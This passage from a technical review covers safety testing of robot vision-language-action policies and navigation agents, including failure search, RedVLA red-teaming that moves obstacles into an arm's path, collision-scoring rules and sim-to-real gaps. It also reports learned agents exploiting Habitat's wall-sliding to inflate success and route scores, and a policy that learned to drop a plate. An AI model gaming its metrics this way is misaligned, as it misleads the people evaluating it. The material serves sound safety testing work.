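Spreading the scenes out made almost no difference, so the gain comes from the prediction. Showing the best of several versions for each policy slightly overstates the gain, but the gaps for the first three policies are far too large for that to explain. OpenVLA failed so often that a search didn't help. A failure here means that the robot didn't lift the object. The study shows that a search can learn where a VLA fails, but it doesn't show whether a search can learn where a VLA collides, because there was no obstacle.

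Failures predicted by a learned model still need to be checked in the simulator. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to propose 50 test configurations, then runs them in the simulator and counts the new failures. With a single learned model and its best search method, it found an average of 10.2 new failures on a parking task, 12.7 with a humanoid and 7.7 with a small self-driving car. Most of the proposals either caused no failure or repeated a known one. No search method was best in every environment, which is a reason to try more than one when testing VLAs too, although the policies tested here learned by trial and error and don't take language instructions.

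### Adaptive stress testing

The methods above fix the scene before the rollout starts. Adaptive stress testing also chooses what happens during it, for example how somebody slides the mug across the table while the arm is moving. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes it as a search for the most likely path to a failure, and applies it to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions between aircraft. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

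$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_T} P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T, a_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E,$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and $E$ is the set of failures. The tester decides what belongs in $E$, which can include near misses.

Suppose the mug's movement at each step follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and a 10 cm shift in one direction would put it in the arm's way. The mug could jump 10 cm in one step and stay still for the next three, or move 2.5 cm in each of four steps. The second sequence is about 12,000 times more likely, so the method favors it. The search therefore finds a failure that a robot might encounter, rather than the most extreme one possible.

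A second learning program controls the disturbances. It receives a higher reward for more probable disturbances and a penalty if the rollout ends without a failure. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) also includes an optional term that distinguishes between rollouts that end without a failure. In the carrot test, the safety margin could be used as this term.

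This method requires more from the simulator than fuzzing does. The simulator must reset to a chosen state, accept a disturbance at every step, and report how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. It can otherwise remain a black box. The tester must supply realistic probabilities for the disturbances, and the "most likely" failure is only as believable as those probabilities. The learning program may also need a very large number of rollouts. Each rollout took about 20 seconds in the fuzzing study, and at that rate 10,000 rollouts would take about 55 hours of computing.

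Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same type of failure repeatedly. For example, if a mug slides into the forearm from 1 cm away, the collision doesn't reveal much about the policy. The researchers added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures. Lee offers another way to filter the results, by looking for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use this to find obstacles that a new version of a policy hits and the old version avoided.

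### RedVLA: moving an obstacle into the arm's way

Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for VLAs by adding one object to an ordinary LIBERO scene without changing the instruction. The search has two stages.

First they run the policy in the original scene and record the gripper's path. They note where the gripper travels, where it closes and where it shakes up and down, then place the new object in one of those regions. They check that the task remains possible and that the object can cause the intended violation. Then they run the policy with the object in place. If nothing goes wrong, they find the point $x^*$ where the gripper came closest to the object's position $p_k$ and move the object towards it:

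$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha_k \frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k \rVert}.$$

The step $\alpha_k$ starts at 1 cm and halves whenever the move would make objects overlap or the scene collapse. For violations that involve grasping, $x^*$ is instead the nearest point where the gripper closed. The search stops at the first violation or after ten rounds. The search needs only the gripper's path and a record of violations, so it works without access to the policy's internals.

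Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs in ten groups of scenarios. Averaged over the groups, the search produced the intended violation in 64.9% of attempts with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π0.5. In the group where the violation was hitting a fragile object, such as a wine bottle, each of the six policies did so in 96% to 97% of attempts, and π0.5 still completed its task in 85.1% of attempts. π0 committed violations in 0.5% of episodes in the original scenes and in 93.2% with the added objects.

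The policies that were better at their tasks also had more violations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that following instructions well makes unsafe behaviour easier to trigger. But much of the difference may arise simply because a capable policy reliably reaches the place where the tester put the bottle, while a poor one may never get there.

Each attempt could use up to ten placements, so the 95.5% figure for π0.5 is not its chance of hitting the object in any one scene. When Zhang and colleagues reran scenes that the search had found for π0.5, the policy committed the violation in 59.3% of single runs, and at least once in five runs 87.7% of the time. The first stage alone, before any adjustment, had produced violations in 57.0% of single runs, so putting the object near the usual path accounted for most of this policy's violations. The adjustment mattered more for OpenVLA-OFT, where it raised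 the single-run figure from 46.9% to 70.5%.

One task in the real-robot check closely resembled the carrot test. A Franka arm running π0 or π0.5 had to put a carrot on a bowl, with cups standing along its path. In two other tasks, the arm moved a cup or a pear with a knife lying on it. The policies succeeded more than 90% of the time without the hazards. With them, the arm knocked over cups or picked up the knife in more than 80% of trials. Each task had only ten trials, and even nine collisions in ten are compatible with a true rate of 56%. Still, the result suggests that the simulated collisions are not just a quirk of LIBERO.

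Zhang and colleagues also used the failures to train a monitor that reads π0's internal signals and stops the arm when it predicts danger. Violations fell from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on unfamiliar ones, while the ordinary success rate fell by 4 and 10 percentage points, respectively. The search can only find violations defined in advance, using objects from a prepared list, so it can't test obstacles that nobody thought to include.

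### Forecasting failures from edited images

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, try to forecast failures without running the policy in the new scene at all. They take camera images from the start of ordinary trials and have an image model edit them, for instance by changing the light or adding a person beside the table. A vision-language model rejects poor edits. The policy then processes each edited image, and the method compares its internal representation of that image with those of familiar images. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly. The forecast is simply

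$$\text{predicted success} = 1 - \text{share of edited images that are anomalies}.$$

The anomaly threshold is based on the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions. Both policies in the study succeeded about 65% of the time, so the threshold is set to mark about 35% of ordinary images as anomalies. If 90% of images were marked as anomalies after a change to the scene, the predicted success rate would be 10%.

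Majumdar and colleagues checked the forecasts for twelve changes in more than 500 trials on a real arm, with at least 20 trials per policy and change. The rank correlation between predicted and real success, which compares only the order of the changes, was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second. The average error was 10 percentage points for the first and 19 for the second. An error of 19 points is too large for setting a safety limit, but the ranking was good enough to guide further training. Adding about 100 demonstrations for each of the three changes with the lowest predicted success raised real success there by a factor of two to seven.

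The method is less useful for obstacles. It uses only the first image of each trial and never computes a movement, so it can't show whether the arm touches anything. It might not flag a familiar-looking mug in the arm's path as an anomaly, even though the arm could hit it. It also can't account for changes that a camera can't see, such as a heavier mug. The edits leave shadows unchanged when the light changes, and they may show a new object inconsistently between the overhead and wrist cameras. The two policies received a marked point in the image instead of a written instruction, so the accuracy figures may not apply to VLAs. The forecasts could help choose which lighting and backgrounds to try first in a simulator that calculates contact.

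### Recovering a failure rate

A search doesn't measure how often a policy would fail in use, because it selects scenes where the policy is likely to fail. *FATE-VLA* describes a drop in GR00T N1.6's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but only the choice of scenes changed between the two tests, not the policy. Neither number is the success rate for a particular kitchen or factory, which depends on how often each scene occurs there.

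Importance sampling corrects for the choice of scenes. Let $p(\xi)$ be the probability of a scene where the robot will work, $q(\xi)$ its probability in the test, and $c(\xi)$ equal 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The real collision rate is

$$\sum_\xi p(\xi)\,c(\xi) = \sum_\xi q(\xi)\,\frac{p(\xi)}{q(\xi)}\,c(\xi) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(\xi_i)}{q(\xi_i)}\,c(\xi_i),$$

where the last sum runs over the $n$ scenes in the test. Each collision counts in proportion to how common its scene really is.

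Suppose an obstacle stands near the arm's path in 1% of real scenes, but the tester puts one there in 500 of 1,000 test scenes. The policy collides 100 times, each time with one of these obstacles.

| Obstacle | Share of real scenes | Share of test scenes | Weight | Test scenes | Collisions | Weighted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the path | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 100 | 2 |
| Elsewhere | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

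The raw collision rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The corrected rate is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. A direct calculation gives the same corrected rate, since 1% of real scenes contain an obstacle near the arm's path and the arm hits a fifth of these obstacles. A random test of the same size would include about ten such scenes and two collisions, far too few to estimate accurately how often the arm hits such obstacles.

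The correction is weak in the second row, where one collision with an obstacle elsewhere would carry a weight of 1.98 and almost double the estimate, to 0.4%. Under the 95% bound for clean runs, 500 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.6% in those scenes, so the real overall rate could be around 0.8%. A tester who puts nearly every scene near the path will get a precise collision rate for the dangerous cases but a very uncertain one for the other 99% of scenes.

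The correction also requires knowing both probabilities. The 1% has to come from observing real workplaces, and if the true share is 3%, the corrected rate becomes 0.6%. The other probability, $q$, is a problem for most of the searches above, because they choose each scene based on all the previous results and may give some scenes no chance of appearing. Weighting cannot account for collisions in those excluded scenes. A sound approach is to search first, then fix a new distribution and draw fresh scenes from it. If half the scenes come from $p$ and half from the regions where the search found failures, $q$ is always at least half of $p$, so no weight can exceed 2.

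### Does the search only find faults in the simulator?

A search for failures may exploit the simulator's mistakes. For example, if the collision geometry fills in the hole in a mug's handle, the simulator registers a collision whenever a fingertip passes through it. Few random scenes would include this, but a search may return dozens that do, because it favours scenes that produce collisions. The failures it ranks highest may then be less realistic than an average failure from a random test.

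The effect of simulator errors depends on the type of failure. An error of a few millimetres in a mug's shape makes no difference when the forearm sweeps through the middle of the mug, but it can determine whether the forearm grazes the mug or misses it. Zhang and colleagues count some violations based on contact forces above 100 newtons, and errors in simulated contact are more likely to affect those results than whether a bottle topples. Their hardware check covered cups and knives, so it supports the collision results better than the force results. They also don't describe the hardware scenes as copies of particular simulated failures, so the check can't show what share of those failures would recur on a real robot.

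The usual way to check whether a simulated failure is genuine is to replay it on the robot, which works well for an individual failure. The tester should choose which failures to replay at random from everything the search found, because picking the most convincing ones would hide the simulator's faults. If 12 out of 20 recur, the share of genuine failures is probably between 36% and 81%. π0.5 repeated its simulated violations in only 59.3% of single runs, so the tester should replay each scene several times before blaming the simulator. Before the replays, the tester can also shift the mug by a few millimetres in simulation and treat any collision that disappears as suspect.

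Replaying only the failures can expose false alarms but not missed failures. If the simulator lets the arm pass through a mug that is part of the background photograph, the search records a success and nobody replays the scene. The tester therefore also needs to replay some of the scenes that the policy passed, particularly those it passed by a small margin.

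## How a simulator detects and scores a collision

A simulator must detect a collision before anyone can replay it on a robot. Different rules for what counts as a collision can give very different collision rates for the same rollouts. As an invented example, suppose the arm in the carrot test touches a coffee mug in three ways. The cut-offs in the last three columns come from published benchmarks.

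| What happens to the mug | Any contact | Contact for over 1 s | Force above 100 N | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forearm brushes it for 0.1 s with a force of 2 N | Yes | No | No | No |
| The gripper knocks it for 0.002 s with a force of 200 N | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The forearm presses it against a wall for 3 s with a force of 20 N | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The strictest rule counts three collisions. Each of the others counts one, which is the slow press under the duration rule and the knock under the force and damage rules. Simulators for wheeled robots often use another kind of rule, based on how far the robot moved.

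### Contact lists from the physics engine

Before searching the physics engine's contact list, the tester has to write down the forbidden pairs for every task, which is slow. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for kitchen and tabletop tasks, derives the forbidden pairs automatically from the task's definition of success. The robot may touch the object it has to move and any drawer or appliance the task involves. A held object may touch the surface it was resting on and its destination. Any other contact is forbidden. In the carrot test, the gripper could touch the carrot, and the carrot could touch the table and the bowl.

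Shapes that already touch in the first frame don't count as colliding until they have separated once, since the policy didn't cause that contact. *MANIGUARD* (2026) has a similar exemption for safety rules that the scene violates before the policy has touched anything.

*SafeManip* has no force threshold. It counts a forbidden contact once the contact has lasted more than 20 recorded frames, which is one second. Huang and colleagues chose this limit because it was the 90th percentile of the contact durations they measured, so it excludes about nine in ten of those contacts. The limit excludes harmless grazes, but it also excludes hard knocks, such as a contact of a fifth of a second that sends a mug off the table. A lower limit would still miss very short knocks, because the software checks for contact only every 50 milliseconds and a knock that lasts two milliseconds will usually fall between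 two checks.

To check the software for false alarms, Huang and colleagues ran it on human demonstrations of the tasks. A reviewer watched all 81 violations it reported, of every kind, and agreed with each one. The reviewer also agreed with 19 cases that the software had passed. When the researchers doubled the contact limit to 40 frames, agreement with the reviewer fell to 75%. The audit is good evidence that the reported violations are real, but 19 passed cases are too few to show how many violations the software misses.

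Learned video models don't output a list of contacts, so a tester might ask a vision-language model to judge contact from the images. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this kind of judgment on 2,940 simulated indoor episodes, using the simulator's contact records as the correct answers. They conclude that a model can describe images fluently and still be an unreliable collision monitor.

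### Contact on a navigation mesh

Habitat, the simulator behind many navigation benchmarks, doesn't calculate forces on the agent's body. It uses a navigation mesh, which is a map of the floor positions where a cylinder of the robot's size fits. If a command would take the agent off the mesh, Habitat shortens the movement. VLN-SAFE, the benchmark in *Successful but Unsafe*, counts each shortened movement as contact. Let $p$ be the agent's position before the command, $p^{\star}$ the position the command asks for, and $p'$ the position the agent reaches. The contact flag is

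$$\kappa = \mathbf{1}\big[\,\lVert p' - p\rVert^2 + 10^{-5} < \lVert p^{\star} - p\rVert^2\,\big],$$

with distances in metres. The small constant only absorbs rounding errors. For a forward step of 0.25 m, the flag equals 1 as soon as the agent falls short by more than about 0.02 millimetres.

After contact, the agent either moves along the edge of the obstacle (**sliding**) or stays roughly where it was (**blocking**), depending on Habitat's settings. For example, if the agent is already touching a wall and tries to step forward at 30 degrees to it, it travels about 22 cm along the wall with sliding and doesn't move with blocking. The flag records contact in both cases.

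Some navigation software can't read the collision flag, so it counts a collision when a forward command moves the agent less than 0.1 mm. This rule detects a collision when the agent drives straight into a wall, but misses one when the agent slides 22 cm along it.

The mesh limits which collisions the flag can record. Only forward steps can trigger the flag, because a cylinder that turns on the spot sweeps out no new space, though a robot with a rectangular base or an outstretched arm could hit something while turning. Objects missing from the mesh can't trigger it either. If a tester puts a new box in a hallway without rebuilding the mesh, the agent may pass straight through the box with no recorded collision.

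### Six agents with sliding and blocking

*Successful but Unsafe* tests six published agents on R2R-CE, a set of written route instructions for scanned buildings. It uses the 1,839 episodes that take place in buildings missing from the training data. Seq2Seq and CMA are recurrent networks from 2020, StreamVLN and OmniNav are navigation VLAs, and ETPNav and ETP-R1 build a map of waypoints as they go. An episode succeeds if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal, measured along the walkable route, and fails if the agent hasn't stopped after 500 actions. Each agent ran the same episodes under both settings. The safe-success rates below follow from the published success rates and the share of successes with contact. All figures are percentages.

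| Agent | Success, sliding | Successes with contact, sliding | Safe success, sliding | Success, blocking | Safe success, blocking | Contact episodes missed by the displacement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 56.8 | 29.2 | 31.4 | 16.2 | 87.6 |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 29.1 | 77.7 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 40.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 38.5 | 34.4 | 27.7 | 22.8 | 80.3 |
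| CMA | 30.2 | 40.9 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 9.3 | 83.9 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 41.5 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 85.4 |

OmniNav has the highest success rate under sliding but only the fourth-highest safe-success rate. It also depends most on sliding, since blocking cuts its success rate by more than half. This dependence makes published success rates hard to compare, and only three of the papers the study surveyed state which setting they used.

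In successful episodes with contact, the first touch typically comes between 32% and 46% of the way through, so contact isn't limited to the last few steps, when an agent might bump into the furniture it was looking for. ETP-R1 averages five collision steps in these episodes. Contact is more common on the longer routes of RxR-CE, a second set of instructions, where it occurs in 79.1% of ETP-R1's successes and 78.3% of ETPNav's.

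The choice of rule matters as much as the choice of setting. With sliding on, 6.4% of ETP-R1's successes involve contact under the displacement rule, compared with 41.7% under the flag. The displacement rule is still useful for finding stuck agents.

Blocking also makes one of the safety figures look better, although the agents are no more careful. The share of successes with contact falls for every agent except ETP-R1, and for StreamVLN it drops from 38.5% to 17.6%. Yet the average share of steps with contact rises from 4.0–8.0% under sliding to 13.9–62.4% under blocking, depending on the agent, because a blocked agent often keeps pushing at the same spot. Many of the episodes with contact then fail, and the safety figure counts only successes. Between 44% and 91% of the successes with contact under sliding become failures under blocking, compared with 11% to 42% of those without contact.

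### Sliding and a real robot

Researchers had known for years that sliding could make simulation results misleading. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues compared runs in Habitat with runs on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. They placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room in three arrangements, scanned each arrangement and imported the scans into the simulator. Nine navigation models each drove five routes per arrangement three times, for 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The models received the coordinates of the goal instead of a written instruction.

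With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, which allowed sliding, nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. The correlation was 0.603 for SPL, a score that multiplies each success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the robot took.

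The models had learned to exploit how Habitat handled contact. An agent could push into an obstacle, and the simulator would slide it around the corner. Habitat then measured the straight line between the agent's positions before and after the slide, even where that line ran through a wall, so some routes appeared shorter than the shortest possible one. The real robot stops when its bump sensors touch something, so it can't slide around obstacles this way.

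| Agreement with the robot | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

Kadian and colleagues found the better settings by testing eleven levels of random error in the robot's movement, with sliding on and off. The best level was zero, which the competition had also used, so turning sliding off accounts for the whole improvement in the table. They chose the settings using the same real runs they report, so the result is somewhat optimistic. With only nine models, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.844 runs from 0.41 to 0.97.

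Blocking can also make the simulator underestimate real performance. One model that was trained with sliding and estimated depth from a colour camera had an SPL of 0.80 in simulation with sliding, 0.44 without it, and 0.58 on the real robot. Removing 5% of the triangles from the scanned surfaces, which left gaps in the scan, lowered the correlation by 23%.

*Out of the Box* (2021) reports the same problem with the same kind of robot. Agents from Habitat slid along walls in simulation and tended to get stuck when they tried to do so in a real building. Blocking is therefore the better default for a robot that stops on contact. But the laboratory comparison covers only success and route length, so it doesn't show whether the simulated agents touched obstacles as often as the robot did.

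### A collision guard and three ways to count

*Successful but Unsafe* also tests a guard, a program that can override an agent's forward steps without retraining the agent. To design it, the researchers scored how well different signals predict contact within the next three actions, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The agents' confidence scored 0.301 to 0.673, depth images 0.759 to 0.832, and a record of where the agent had already been blocked 0.862 to 0.981. That record can't predict a first contact at a new spot, so the guard also uses depth.

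It works as follows:

1. If a forward step moves the agent less than 1 cm, the guard stores the position and heading and vetoes later attempts to repeat the step.
2. Before each forward step, it uses the current depth images to predict the gap to the nearest surface, and vetoes the step if the gap would be under 5 cm.
3. After a veto, it looks for a clear heading up to 90 degrees to either side, turns the agent, tries one step and returns control. If the agent was about to stop anyway, the guard lets it stop.

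The guard starts letting steps through after three depth vetoes in a row or twelve in an episode, because depth images can be wrong and an agent that never moves can't finish. Each cell in the table gives the result under blocking without the guard, then with it. A collision step is one forward command that ends in contact, and a collision event is an unbroken run of such steps.

| Agent | Success (%) | Safe success (%) | Collision steps per episode | Collision events per episode |
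|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5 / 57.4 | 29.1 / 39.2 | 18.1 / 3.2 | 2.60 / 2.65 |
| ETPNav | 41.5 / 52.2 | 28.3 / 37.9 | 21.1 / 3.0 | 2.15 / 2.51 |
| OmniNav | 31.4 / 60.7 | 16.2 / 27.0 | 18.7 / 7.1 | 3.36 / 6.27 |
| StreamVLN | 27.7 / 50.1 | 22.8 / 29.7 | 201.5 / 6.8 | 46.78 / 6.29 |
| CMA | 12.1 / 24.7 | 9.3 / 12.7 | 299.8 / 6.3 | 3.63 / 5.78 |

The guard removes 62% to 98% of collision steps and raises every agent's success and safe-success rates. But OmniNav's collision events nearly double, because the guard breaks one long push against a wall into several short touches. The number of steps may matter more when a robot is scraping paint off a door frame, but each additional touch could topple a vase.

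Based on the figures in the table, the guard raises the share of StreamVLN's successes that involve contact from 17.6% to about 41%, even though the agent's collision steps fall by 97%. This happens because the guard lets many episodes succeed that would have failed after a collision, and these count as successes with contact. A developer who watched only that share would think the guard had made StreamVLN less safe. The safe-success rate avoids this problem because its denominator is all episodes.

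Most of the extra successes come from agents that would otherwise have got stuck. For ETP-R1, the memory of blocked steps alone raises success to 57.6% but leaves the safe-success rate at 29.1%. Adding the depth check raises the safe-success rate to 39.2%. When perfect knowledge of the navigation mesh replaces both signals, the same guard reaches a safe-success rate of 61.3%, so its main weakness is failing to detect obstacles in time. Under sliding, where agents rarely get stuck, the guard barely changes success but raises the safe-success rate by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

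These results concern contact with a fixed map, without moving people or objects. The collision flag doesn't record force or speed, so a brush against a curtain rail and a crash into a glass door look the same. Nobody has tested the guard on a physical robot. The guard needs depth images from all around the robot, which a robot with a single forward camera doesn't have.

### Rules that unfold over time

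Whether a contact is acceptable can depend on what happens next. Suppose a robot is closing a drawer with a mug sticking out of it. The drawer will hit the mug, which may do no harm if the arm backs off but will if the arm keeps pushing. Many safety benchmarks for robot arms, including SafeLIBERO, check the scene one moment at a time, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

Huang and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Slightly simplified, their rule for the drawer is

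$$\Box\big(\text{hit} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{timeout} \;\,\mathsf{U}\;\, \text{retracting})\big).$$

The square means "at every step of the rollout", the arrow means "if, then", $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". Whenever the closing drawer hits something, the arm must start to back off before a timeout of 100 frames (five seconds).

A program translates the formula into an automaton, which has a small set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. At each frame, the software uses the simulator's data to determine which of the named conditions are true, and the automaton moves to its next state. In this invented example, the drawer hits the mug twice.

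| Frame | What is true | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drawer is closing and touches nothing | Ready |
| 40 | The drawer hits the mug | Waiting for the arm to back off |
| 90 | The arm backs off | Ready |
| 200 | The drawer hits the mug again | Waiting for the arm to back off |
| 300 | The timeout expires | Violation |

*SafeManip* gives each rule a separate recovery condition. Once that condition holds after a violation, the automaton restarts, so the software can count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts. An ordinary automaton would stay in the violation state until the end of the rollout and not record later violations.

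Rules that sound right often give the wrong result on real data. Under the rule "once the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until release", a rollout that ends with a carrot still safely in the gripper fails, because the release never comes. But a rollout in which the carrot slips out and lands on the table can pass, because the slip may look like a release. *SafeManip* therefore accepts a stable grasp that lasts to the end of the rollout, and a second rule requires some sign that the robot meant to let go, such as an opening gripper or a surface under the object. It has 20 such rules in eight categories, including collisions, dropped objects and reaching into a half-open drawer.

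The benchmark covers seven policies, with 50 rollouts of each task. On LIBERO, each policy broke at least one rule in between 3% and 27% of its rollouts. Five of the policies attempted RoboCasa365, a set of longer and more varied kitchen tasks, where the range was 29% to 42%. Violations occurred in 60% of rollouts of long tasks, compared with 12% for the simplest tasks.

A longer task also gives a policy more opportunities to break a rule, and a policy that never picks up an object can't drop one. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied. On LIBERO, the correlation between success and this violation rate was −0.99, so the more successful policies were also safer. On RoboCasa365 it was +0.66, and they conclude that more capable policies aren't necessarily safer on complex tasks. That correlation isn't statistically significant, and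 five policies are too few to support the conclusion.

A comparison of three training methods for one model, GR00T N1.5, is better evidence. Better training raised the success rate from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, so the robot was not noticeably safer each time a rule applied. The kinds of violation changed, with fewer unstable grasps and more objects that missed their container.

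All of these rules use the exact positions and contacts that the simulator provides. To apply the rules on a real robot, the tester would have to estimate positions and contacts from cameras and touch sensors, and errors in those estimates would produce false violations and hide real ones.

### Scoring damage instead of touch

Many contacts are harmless, such as those a person makes when clearing a table. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) try to score harm directly in *OopsieVerse*. Their software, DamageSim, starts every tracked object with a health value of 100 and lowers it when the object is exposed to too much force, heat or liquid. DamageSim works with two existing simulators, but only one of them supports the heat and liquid calculations.

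For contact, the software takes all the forces on an object at each physics step and splits each one into a part along the direction in which the object is accelerating and a part at right angles to it. $F_\parallel$ is the sum of the sizes of the first parts, which are large in a sudden knock. $F_\perp$ is the sum of the sizes of the others, which are large when something squeezes the object in place. The loss of health in that step is

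$$d = \Lambda \,\max\big(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0\big).$$

The threshold $E$ is the load the object can take without harm, $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage builds up beyond it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to knocks and to squeezing. Adding the sizes of the forces matters because two gripper fingers push an egg in opposite directions, so the egg can break even though the net force on it is close to zero.

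The table lists some of the published settings. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the force a sudden knock needs to remove all of an object's health in one step, assuming forces are measured in newtons.

| Object | Threshold $E$ | Damage rate $\Lambda$ | Knock that destroys it in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 15 | 100 | 16 N |
| Beer bottle | 15 | 100 | 16 N |
| Water glass | 50 | 100 | 51 N |
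| Plate | 50 | 10 | 60 N |
| Coffee cup | 150 | 1 | 250 N |

When the forearm presses a mug against a wall with 20 N, the wall pushes back with another 20 N, so $F_\perp$ is 40 N, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the load is 20 N. A coffee cup loses no health under this load, but a wineglass, with its threshold of 15 N, loses 500 points, five times as many as it has. For the most fragile objects, the score is effectively a force threshold, because one newton of load separates no damage from total destruction.

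The settings are approximate, and users can edit them. They treat a beer bottle as being as delicate as a wineglass and more fragile than a water glass, which seems unlikely. The formula also doesn't account for time, so a coffee cup that survives the first step can lose twice as much health if the simulator divides the same contact into twice as many steps. A tester who changes the step length therefore also needs to adjust the damage rate.

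Balaji and colleagues ran GR00T, without extra training, on eight household tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of episodes, but did so without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88%, and without damage in 8%. It moved an object from the counter to the microwave in just 20% of episodes, but none of those successes caused damage. The paper reports 30 episodes per task, although every percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 episodes better.

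These damage rates can't be used as collision rates, because the robot itself counts as a damageable object and the main risk in the door and stove tasks is that the robot will strain the hinge, the knob or its own arm. A tester who wants to know about unseen obstacles should report each object's health separately. The definition of a safe success varies within the paper. GR00T's episodes had to be free of damage, while other experiments accepted a rollout if every object kept more than 95 points of health.

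Developers can also use the damage score in training. In one task, the robot held a plate above a counter and had to put it down on a target. A policy rewarded only for getting the plate there learned to drop it, since that was quickest. With an added penalty for damage, more than 80% of rollouts ended with the plate on the target and undamaged, compared with almost none without the penalty.

The researchers then tested policies for two other tasks on a real arm. For each task, one policy was trained on demonstrations collected without damage feedback, and the other on a set that excluded damaging demonstrations. They ran 20 trials for each training method. Unsafe behaviour, such as toppling a bottle or spilling water on a laptop, occurred in 75% of trials with the first method and 15% with the second. Task completion was about the same, at 70% and 75%.

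This is strong evidence that the damage score can identify bad demonstrations. It doesn't show that a real wineglass breaks at 16 N, because people judged the real trials by eye without measuring the forces. The policies also received object positions instead of camera images, so the trials didn't test whether a robot would notice a fragile object.

Nobody knows the right thresholds in advance, so the tester should save the duration, force and object names for every contact. They can then rescore the same rollouts with a threshold half or twice as high and check whether the same policy still scores as the safer of the two.

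## Physical differences between the simulator and the robot

Every collision score depends on distances that the simulator calculated, and these can be wrong by enough to change the score. If the simulated forearm passes the mug with 3 cm to spare, the real one might pass at 5 cm or hit it. Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes into four groups: perception (what the sensors record), dynamics (how objects move and make contact), actuation (how the motors carry out commands) and system design, which includes communication delays and safety stops. They describe most causes without saying how much error each one adds, so those figures have to come from separate measurements.

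### Camera images and depth readings

An inaccurate image changes the robot's distance from an obstacle only if it makes the policy choose a different path. Fast renderers often assume an ideal camera and leave out lens flare, colour fringes and the distortion that occurs when a moving camera records an image line by line. There is no general way to convert these errors into centimetres of clearance, because some policies are much more sensitive to them than others.

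Errors in depth readings are easier to measure. They matter for many navigation systems, and also for safety filters that use depth to protect a VLA that receives only colour images. A stereo depth camera measures the shift $d$ of a point between its two images and computes the distance $z = fB/d$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the gap between the lenses. A small random error $\sigma_d$ in the shift therefore causes a depth error of

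$$\sigma_z \approx \frac{z^2}{fB}\,\sigma_d,$$

so doubling the distance quadruples the noise.

*Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) fits a noise model to two real cameras. At the robot's typical working distance, the wrist camera has 0.19 mm of noise and 16.4% of its pixels missing, while the camera beside the robot has 2.86 mm of noise and 2.1% missing. Neither noise level would cause a collision at a 3 cm clearance, but the missing pixels could if they cover the mug's handle and the software treats them as empty space. The noise model leaves out stray readings at the edges of objects, which especially matter for thin obstacles such as cables.

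Glass causes much larger errors. According to *When Depth Lies* (2026), a transparent object may give no reading, or the depth of whatever is behind it. If a drinking glass stands 20 cm in front of a wall, the second error makes the nearest surface appear 20 cm too far away, and nothing marks the reading as invalid. For wheeled robots, *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) describes how reflective floors and glass hide real boundaries or create false obstacles.

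Simulators usually calculate depth directly from the 3D scene, so a simulated drinking glass is as easy to detect as a mug. A robot using a safety filter tested this way may avoid every glass in simulation and still hit one in the real world.

### How a physics engine computes contact

Once the physics engine has found which collision geometries touch, it calculates the contact forces and updates every object's speed and position. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, write the update as

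$$M v = M v^f + J^\top \lambda.$$

Here $v^f$ is the velocity that the objects would have without contact, $v$ is their velocity with it, and $M$ contains their masses and resistance to turning. The impulse $\lambda$ is force multiplied by time, and $J$ relates the motion of the objects to the motion at the contact points. The engine has to find a $\lambda$ that obeys three rules:

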